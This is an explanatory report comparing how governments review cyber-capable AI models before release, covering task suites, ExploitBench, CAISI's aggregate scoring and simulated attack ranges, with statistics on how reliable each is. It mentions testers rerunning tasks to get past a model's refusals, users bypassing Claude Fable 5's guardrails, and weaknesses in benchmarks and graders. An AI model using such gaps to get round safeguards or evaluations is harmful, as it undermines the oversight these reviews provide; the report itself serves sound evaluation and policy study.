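# Government review of cyber-capable AI models before release: the methods compared by speed and reliability

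## What a pre-release review is and how to judge it

A pre-release review is any examination of an AI model, by or for a government, before the public or a wider group of users gets access to it. The reviews described here concern cyber-capable models, which need little human help to find or exploit software flaws or to carry out the steps of a network attack. Reviewers may set the model separate tasks, run it on a simulated network, try to get past its safeguards, or read the evidence its developer supplies. Governments have also arranged early access to models and helped choose their first users. In June 2026, the US government ordered a developer to cut off access to a model already on the market. These methods differ greatly in how long they take and how often they could be wrong.

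### Dual use, and what happened in April 2026

Cyber capability is dual-use, meaning the same skill serves defence and attack. Someone repairing a program must first find the flaw, and often writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) to show that it is serious. An attacker does the same work but uses the exploit instead of reporting the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that a model that helps banks and hospitals patch their systems could also help someone freeze payment networks or shut the hospitals down.

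A high score on a test of flaw-finding is not by itself a reason to hold a model back, because much depends on who gets the model first and how fast they patch. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) points out that an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard every route, and cites early polling in which experts tended to give attackers the advantage, at least in the short term. The developer Anthropic is more hopeful. In its announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026), it treats the same capabilities as a possible lasting advantage for defenders if they act before such models spread.

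The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked these skills since 2023, before the policy existed, at first by questioning models in a chat window and later with harder practical exercises. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before UK AISI's spring 2026 tests. Test results for models that weak gave little reason to delay a release.

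On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to large technology and finance companies, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. UK AISI then tested the model independently and found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which no earlier model had done.

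Within days of Anthropic's announcement, the White House was responding. By 17 April its chief of staff was planning to meet Anthropic's chief executive about the model, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). This was a change of course. On his first day in office, President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's AI order, which had asked developers for safety evaluations, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recalls. Now his officials were considering a formal government role in vetting new models, and Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) describes the plan as modelled on Britain's approach. The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with three more developers on 5 May. On 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government access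 to the most cyber-capable models.

### What counts as a review

Developers also test their own models, and most large developers have published frameworks that call for further scrutiny or stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum finds two cyber thresholds in common use: the model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or it can run an attack from end to end without human intervention. But the developer chooses the tests, interprets words such as "significantly" and decides what to do next. Such testing becomes part of a pre-release review only when a government, or someone acting for it, examines the evidence. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, quoted in Cybersecurity Dive, argued that companies cannot do national-security testing alone and need government expertise.

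A licence is a permission that a developer must have to release a model lawfully, whereas a review produces a finding that the developer may be free to ignore. US officials considered both in spring 2026. Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, on releasing models after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Other officials wanted the government to see models before release but have no power to block them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), followed this second approach and states that its section on frontier models must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

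Critics doubt that the distinction has survived in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the arrangement voluntary in name only. The handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series lends this view some support. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first offered the models only to entities the government had vetted. A developer that expects trouble if it releases a model without approval has less freedom than the text of the order gives it.

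Monitoring after release tracks how people misuse a model, what new ways they find around its safeguards, and whether an update has changed it. The same agency may do both this monitoring and the pre-release review. The US agreements provide for assessment before and after deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Even a thorough assessment of a model that anyone can already download is not a pre-release review.

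### What counts as a release

"Before release" sounds like a date on a calendar, but a model usually reaches its users in steps, and people attach the word to different ones:

- Staff at the developer use the model internally.
- Selected partners get access, typically under conditions.
- The public can use the model through the developer's own service.
- The developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, and anyone can copy and run it.

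Mythos Preview shows how far apart the steps of a release can be. When Anthropic announced it as an "unreleased" model on 7 April, the company had been using it to look for flaws for some weeks, and many of the partners had had it for several weeks. A government test on 8 April would have come before public release but well after release to partners. It would still have been a pre-release review, since a wider group had yet to get the model, but it could no longer have influenced the partners' access.

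The same ambiguity affects accounts of the executive order. The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", meaning organisations chosen to use the model early. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as running before public release, and Breaking Defense (2026) writes of 30 days "prior to publication". Under the order's wording, the public may have to wait longer, because trusted partners get the model first and the order doesn't set how long that stage lasts. "Release" has yet another meaning in export-control law. A Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic notes that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau has said that merely potential access is not a release.

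Publishing the weights is the only one of the four steps that nobody can reverse. While a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can change its filters, close accounts or switch it off. Zhang observes that the developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights, and that those people can also remove the model's safety training. A mistake in reviewing an open-weight model is therefore much harder to correct than one in reviewing a hosted model.

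### Three questions, and who examines them

Reviewers may want to know what a model can do, what a user can get it to do despite its safeguards, or who should have access to it. Each question calls for different evidence.

Testers usually work with a model's safeguards switched off when measuring what it can do, because a refusal would hide the skill. According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose. Finding out what a user can obtain requires testing the product as it will be sold, with its refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks in place, and having experts try to defeat them. Deciding who should have access requires judging people and institutions. A hospital's security team may have good reason to use a model that an anonymous customer should not have, and testing the model cannot establish which customer is which.

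Two of Anthropic's later models illustrate the separation. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to the public in June 2026, as essentially Mythos with guardrails added. The two models therefore had much the same underlying ability, and a capability test could not have shown whether Fable 5 was fit for the public, because that depended on the guardrails. After reports that users could get around them, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the model, so evidence about the guardrails led to a decision about access.

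Four public bodies matter most here:

- CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a small unit of the standards agency NIST in the Commerce Department that tests models under voluntary agreements; NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its new official name.
- The NSA, the US National Security Agency, is an intelligence agency whose director decides, under the executive order, which models are cyber-capable enough to fall within the order's arrangements.
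- UK AISI is a British government body that evaluates risks from advanced AI and publishes many of its cyber results.
- The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, a law that imposes documentation and transparency duties on them.

### Speed

Speed here means the elapsed time from when reviewers get access to when they have a finding, and from that finding to a decision about the release.

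Speed matters because models keep improving during a review. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. At the February rate, the best models improve by about 16 per cent on that measure in 30 days. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but it is unclear whether they mark a new pace or a single jump.

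Public documents rarely give enough detail to measure the first interval properly. UK AISI had published its results on Mythos Preview by 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, when Willison (2026) commented on them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. But the institute had early access to the model, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes, and its published evaluation does not give the date that access began. The testing may therefore have taken longer than the week between the two publications.

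A decision can be slow even when the review produces a finding quickly. The finding may leave out something officials need to know. UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but it could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, which an official deciding on a release would want to know. Officials may also have to consult one another. The Federal Register text requires the NSA's director to confer with at least three other senior officials before designating a model. The Brennan Center also expects agencies and developers to disagree at times about how serious a problem is and how to fix it, and adds that even agreed fixes take time. It says nobody knows what would happen if the 30 days ran out before a problem was resolved.

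A government can also act before a review has produced a finding. The Brennan Center points out that the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's models before the new classified testing could have begun. The speed of such a decision should not count in the review's favor.

### Reliability

Reviewers give a false clearance when they judge a model less capable than it is, and raise a false alarm when they judge it more dangerous than it is. After a false clearance, attackers may get a tool that nobody has prepared for. A false alarm largely harms defenders, who wait for a tool that could have helped them patch. When reviewers test safeguards, the corresponding mistakes are passing a filter that users can get around and rejecting one over a bypass that gives them nothing of value.

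Both errors can affect the same test. UK AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there may overstate what a model would achieve against a real company. But Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process in one attempt, so the same results may understate what an attacker with more money could achieve with it.

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A model that completes an attack is capable of it, at least under the conditions of the test, but a model may fail because it lacks the skill or because the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts.

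Repeatability, the third part of reliability, is how consistently a test gives the same result when it is run again. Language models vary from one attempt to the next, and Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's simulated company attack in three attempts out of ten. If its true success rate is 30 per cent, a single attempt would fail seven times out of ten, and five attempts would all fail about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). A tester who saw only those failures could report in good faith that the model was unable to complete the attack. A repeatable result can still be wrong, because a flawed test can give the same wrong answer every time.

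Nobody outside government can say how often reviews have erred, and probably nobody inside can either. Calculating an error rate requires comparing past verdicts with the truth about each model, which is hard to establish. If reviewers clear a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been harmless, or attackers may not have tried to use it, or their victims may not have noticed. If a government holds a model back, the harm it feared does not occur whether or not the model was dangerous, so a false alarm looks the same as a correct decision.

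The list of verdicts is also mostly missing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that its testing standards were unclear. NIST later removed the press release announcing the new agreements. The executive order classifies the government's cyber benchmarking and provides for sharing its assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework but would not disclose the contents. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

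The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The article contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, analyses the data and shares it with the public. UK AISI comes closer to that practice by publishing scores, numbers of attempts and the known weaknesses of its tests. Readers can use these to judge how far to trust a particular result, but not to work out how often UK AISI's assessments have proved wrong.

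## Capability tests with separate tasks

UK AISI and CAISI measure models' cyber skills with fixed sets of separate security problems. Each problem tests one skill or a short chain of skills, such as breaking into a web application or working out what a program does without its source code. Because the problems stay the same, testers can compare a new model's score with the scores of models tested months earlier.

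### How a test runs

Many of the problems are capture-the-flag exercises, a format from hacking competitions. The testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a target system where the model can reach it only by exploiting a weakness. They give the model an isolated computer with ordinary security tools. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to that computer and returns the output. The model works without human help until it finds the flag or reaches its limit on text or turns. A script checks the answer, so no expert has to read the attempt.

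Testers repeat each task because a model's results vary between attempts. UK AISI allowed five attempts per task in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison from summer 2026, and usually ten in its earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The score depends heavily on how testers combine the attempts. A model with a 30 per cent chance of success on every attempt scores 30 per cent on average, but about 83 per cent if testers count a task as solved when any one of five attempts succeeds.

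Testers switch off some or all of a model's safeguards. Developers put some safeguards around a model, such as filters that block certain requests, and train others into it. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI disabled the outer filters on the American models it used for comparison but left the trained refusals in place. A low score may therefore partly reflect refusals. UK AISI encountered a few refusals when it tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and got past them by rerunning the refused tasks.

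### UK AISI's task suite

UK AISI's suite had 95 tasks when the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and 96 by the summer. It has four levels of difficulty, which correspond to the experience a person would need. To compare new models with old ones, UK AISI uses a subset of 70 tasks:

| Level | Experience a person would typically need | Tasks in the subset |
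|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The security firms Crystal Peak Security and Irregular helped build the harder tasks, which include writing exploits, attacking encryption and unpacking disguised malware. The easier levels no longer distinguish between the best models, because every frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026 and GPT-5.5 scored 99 per cent at practitioner level.

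On the expert tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. The Decoder notes that this 2.8-point gap is within the statistical margin of error. Chance variation between attempts and tasks could easily produce such a gap between two equally capable models, and a second round of testing might well reverse the order.

### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets with a single hard problem. It uses 41 flaws, all reported in 2024 or later, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable program, a short description and the patch that fixed it. The test therefore measures skill at writing exploits and provides little evidence of skill at finding flaws. Attackers do the same kind of work when they study a newly published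 patch to target people who have not installed it.

Several earlier tests counted a crash as a success. Lee and Brumley object that crashing a program falls far short of controlling it, and that a pass-or-fail score doesn't show where a model got stuck. They split the work into 16 milestones in five tiers. The lowest tier only requires the model to reach the faulty code. Higher tiers require it to trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside the engine and extend that control past the engine's protective barrier. The top tier is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

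A program grades every attempt automatically. On the lowest tier, it records whether the model's submission reached the faulty code, and on the next, it compares how the flawed and patched versions behave. On the three higher tiers, it uses fresh random values so that a model cannot pass by printing the expected answer. It gives credit on these tiers only when the exploit works in all three rounds of a check, which undercounts exploits that work some of the time. Lee and Brumley limited each attempt to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They did not limit time or money because providers differ in speed and price for reasons unrelated to a model's skill.

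The researchers gave nine models three attempts at each flaw and counted every milestone reached in any of the three. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight publicly available models did so in the main set-up, although GPT-5.5 did once when the researchers ran it through OpenAI's own coding tool. The gap would have looked much smaller if the test had stopped at triggering the flaw, since Mythos Preview got that far on 37 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 27.

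CAISI has since run both models on ExploitBench and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, its own set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag problems, and published a standard error for each score. The standard error, shown after the ±, is roughly how far a score would typically move if CAISI repeated the test. On the capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 ± 2.7 and Mythos Preview 65.6 ± 2.8. If the two errors are independent, the difference of 4.9 points has a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.9. By convention, a difference should be about twice its standard error before anyone relies on it, and this one is only 1.3 times. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview led by 57.2 ± 1.1 to 40.7 ± 1.1, a difference more than ten times its standard error.

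Two models can therefore score about the same on one respectable test and far apart on another. Because GPT-5.5 nearly tied with Mythos Preview on UK AISI's expert tasks and was already generally available, The Decoder suggested that Anthropic had not needed its extra caution over Mythos Preview. The ExploitBench results count against that suggestion. Epoch AI, a research group, attributes some of the confusion to comparisons that used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. It adds that models were scoring near the maximum on many of the first benchmarks, which made the later version's lead in exploit development hard to see.

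### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench in a joint review of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July and said it would publish the weights on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The agencies published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the hosted launch and four days before the weights were due. The assessment was therefore a pre-release review of the open weights only.

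ExploitBench scores models by the share of milestones they reach, so a model can score points without completing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June, scored 24 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20.

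Refusals are unlikely to explain the low score, because the agencies found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the work. Chance could have lowered the score slightly. If the model had the same independent chance of success on every task, a result of 0 out of 41 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is still far below the leading models' rate of nearly half.

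Comparing scores across reports requires more care. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July, gives the model 21.4 ± 0.9 on ExploitBench, about three points lower than in the Kimi K3 assessment two weeks later. For a difference of that size, a change in set-up or scoring seems more likely than chance. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is safer to rely on than a comparison across the two reports because both scores come from the same report.

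A larger uncertainty is that the agencies could run only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so they gave it a wider confidence interval than the other models. But the interval cannot account for the possibility that exploit-writing is a poor guide to Kimi K3's other skills, and there are signs that it may be. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, despite scoring zero at the highest level of ExploitBench. The security firm Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was much more reliable over long sessions than GLM-5.2, and that it had begun to solve tasks in a suite on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. A reviewer who considered only Kimi K3's failure to write exploits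 at that highest level could have wrongly cleared the model.

### CAISI's aggregate score

CAISI combines results from several tests into one score for each model, to compare models that did not all take the same tests. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same answers. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. A model gets a high score for solving tasks that other models fail, and tasks are rated as difficult when only strong models solve them.

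On the scale that CAISI uses in its charts, the odds that a model solves a task are

odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, or about 91 per cent, and another 400 points raise the odds to 100 to 1, or about 99 per cent. The same gain in points can therefore change the success rate a lot or hardly at all, depending on how hard the task already was for the model.

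DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28 on the version of this scale that covers all of CAISI's subjects, including mathematics and science. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance. Kimi K3's wide interval is on the separate scale that CAISI fits for cyber tasks.

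The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every task in the set. This is a weakness, because GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview rank differently on capture-the-flag problems than on writing browser exploits. Averaging the two skills would hide the one that worries a government most. But the formula can save time. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond problems and used the fitted difficulties to estimate a score of 32 per cent on the whole set.

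### Time horizons

UK AISI also expresses its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. Length is the time a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate holds only for tasks like those in the suite and for a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others.

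UK AISI plotted the best models' horizons by date and estimated that they doubled every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, a horizon grows to about 2.8 times its original length at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

The 4.7-month estimate does not depend heavily on any single model: leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures horizons for software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. The horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which are well above both trends, are much less certain. The suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once UK AISI removed the token limit. To estimate a horizon, testers need to see where a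 model starts to fail, and these two hardly failed at these lengths.

### Saturation and memorised answers

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". For example, Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in mid-May, and less than four months later, in early September, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, against 78.5 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

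OpenAI suspected that Astra's score was too high. The 41 flaws and their patches were public, so Astra's training data could have included them or published exploits for them. Testers call this contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to achieve arbitrary code execution.

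OpenAI made its own version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. *Path to Astra* (2026) gives contamination as the reason. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on the new flaws and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 per cent, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Memory cannot be assumed to explain the whole drop from 100 to 39 per cent, because OpenAI scored the two tests differently. On the original ExploitBench, it combined five attempts at each flaw and gave full credit if any of them reached arbitrary code execution, with partial credit for lower milestones. The 39 per cent is a rate of arbitrary code execution, presumably averaged over repeated attempts, since a single verdict on each of 20 flaws could only give a multiple of five per cent. Astra could have succeeded every time on about two flaws in five and never on the others, or it could have had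 a 39 per cent chance on each flaw. In the second case, five attempts would succeed at least once on about 92 per cent of the flaws. OpenAI adds that some of the new flaws may not allow arbitrary code execution, which would make a score of 100 per cent impossible. The older model's 5.5 per cent is also too low, because the limit of 300 turns cut its attempts short. With looser limits, it scored 11.5 per cent.

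Astra was very capable even by the lower figure. During the new test, it found and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI concluded from its benchmarks and from separate expert-led tests that the model had reached "Critical", the cyber threshold in its safety framework that calls for the strongest safeguards. The contaminated score exaggerated one skill but did not lead to a false alarm about the model as a whole.

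Private tasks protect a test against contamination, but it can still become saturated. SRE-Bench, which tests how well models analyse programs without their source code, uses 19 privately developed programs, and Astra still solved 99.2 per cent of the problems within four attempts. Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, a harder test that has 869 challenges and gives no credit for partial progress.

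Choosing the tests in advance also helps make the results reliable. In DeepSeek's own published results, its V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI committed to a set of tests before seeing any results, including some non-public ones, and found the model's performance closer to that of an American model released eight months earlier.

The automatic graders can be wrong too. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-Bench Pro, another test based on browser engines, could not reliably identify which flaw a model's solution had triggered. OpenAI added a second check by an AI agent and reported the problem to the maintainer.

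### What the method settles quickly

Once a test suite exists, reviewers can rank a new model against earlier ones within days or weeks. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared seven days after the model's hosted launch. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which also covered mathematics, science and safeguards, is dated 22 days after that model's release.

Cost is seldom an obstacle for a government. UK AISI estimates that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800. ExploitBench is more expensive for the strongest models. Testing Mythos Preview cost Lee and Brumley an average of $204 per attempt, or about $25,000 for three attempts at all 41 flaws. UK AISI has also released a tool, optstop, that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or stable enough.

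A quick ranking is useful to an official who already knows what the earlier models can do. If a new model scores well below one that has been on sale for months, its release probably adds little danger, provided the tests cover the skills that matter and the weights stay private. The score is less helpful when the new model ranks highest, because no earlier release is comparable. The score also doesn't show what customers could get from the model with its safeguards on.

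Separate tasks also leave out much of the work in a real attack, where an intruder has to choose targets, keep track of stolen passwords and recover from mistakes over many hours. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the separate tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on a simulated company network. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked a particular cyber skill or because it failed to sustain a long plan.

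## Simulated attacks on test networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model attempts a whole attack. Each problem the model solves leads to another, whereas a separate task ends when the model finds the flag. The model has to choose between routes, recognise dead ends and go back. The AI Security Institute built its ranges because real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

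UK AISI and CAISI define a range as a set of machines, services and flaws that experts have arranged into a chain of attack steps, starting at the point of initial access. Each attempt begins with the model already connected to the network, so these ranges don't test how well a model could get into an organisation from outside, where many real attacks fail.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, the range that UK AISI has used most, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnets, or separate sections. The model starts without any passwords, according to The Decoder, and must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking data out of it. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The institute allows a model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit it uses for measuring time horizons.

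Testers record how many steps the model completes as well as whether it finishes, which lets them compare models that all fail. According to TechInformed, though, the steps are checkpoints that involve unequal amounts of work, since the later ones take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 16 has therefore done less than half of the work in the attack.

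Mythos Preview completed this range in three of ten attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unfinished attempts must have stopped at about step 18 on average. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came next, with an average of 16 steps.

UK AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete it, but it got stuck in the section on ordinary office computing, so the result showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. This can happen on any range whose steps must be completed in order, because a model that fails an early step never attempts the later ones. Treating the result as proof that Mythos Preview could not attack industrial systems would have risked a false clearance.

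UK AISI later received a newer checkpoint, or saved development version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. UK AISI concluded that capability can jump between versions of the same model, without a new release. A correct verdict on an early checkpoint may therefore not apply to the version that is released.

Published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones differ by only one success. Digital Today reported 2 successes in 10 attempts when UK AISI first evaluated the model. UK AISI later reported 3 of 10 in its own post, without explaining the change. The later figure is better to use because it comes directly from the institute.

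In July, UK AISI and CAISI ran Kimi K3 on the same range, The Last Ones, and it completed the range in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. By then four publicly released models with closed weights had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 out of 10 attempts. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access to the network. UK AISI had said almost the same of Mythos Preview three months earlier. Moonshot then published Kimi K3's weights for anyone to download.

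### How much ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for chance. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method that works with small samples, gives the range of true success rates that are compatible with a result. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, the ends of the interval are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

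For 3 successes in 10 attempts, this comes to (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. Mythos Preview's result in April is therefore consistent with a true success rate as low as one in nine or as high as three in five.

| Range | Model | Completed attacks | True rates that fit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
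| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (later figure) | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which by itself is weak evidence of improvement over the earlier version. The two versions' intervals overlap, and if both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, ten attempts each would produce a gap of three or more successes about one time in four. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

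A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 28 per cent. If Kimi K3's true rate is 10 per cent, as its single success suggests, all ten attempts would fail about 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the agencies would then have had no completed attack to report. To lower that upper limit to 5 per cent, testers would need 73 attempts that all failed.

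Even a 5 per cent success rate may be too high for a government to accept, since an attacker can run the model against many companies and needs only some of the attacks to work. Ten failures are not enough to clear a model without other evidence that it is weak, such as how few steps it completes. A model that never gets past step 11 is much less likely to have a high true success rate than one that repeatedly stops at step 31.

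Once a model has completed a single attack, further attempts serve only to estimate how reliably it succeeds.

These intervals account only for chance variation between attempts on the same network. A hundred attempts on The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but a company with different software and layout might be much easier or harder to attack. Because UK AISI had only two ranges in spring 2026, it left them out of its time-horizon estimates.

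### What the early ranges left out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and it does not penalize a model for actions that would set off a security alert. In a real company, staff might notice a clumsy first attempt and disconnect the machine it came from. The model would then have no chance to recover from its mistake, although recovery is one of the skills the range is meant to measure.

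The range's designers also build in a route to the final goal, so a model that gets stuck still has something to find if it keeps searching. A well-run real network may have no route that attackers can find in the time they have.

UK AISI acknowledged these limits in its April report. It expected ranges without defences to become too easy to reveal differences between the best models. It planned new ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and real-time incident response.

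### Zero Energy

UK AISI published the first results from its hardest range, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped review its security. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by UK AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, says the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way in when nobody has planted one.

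The company in Zero Energy keeps its corporate, management and research accounts in separate systems. Its protections include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection software on its machines. To succeed, a model had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that UK AISI gave the models this objective and nothing else.

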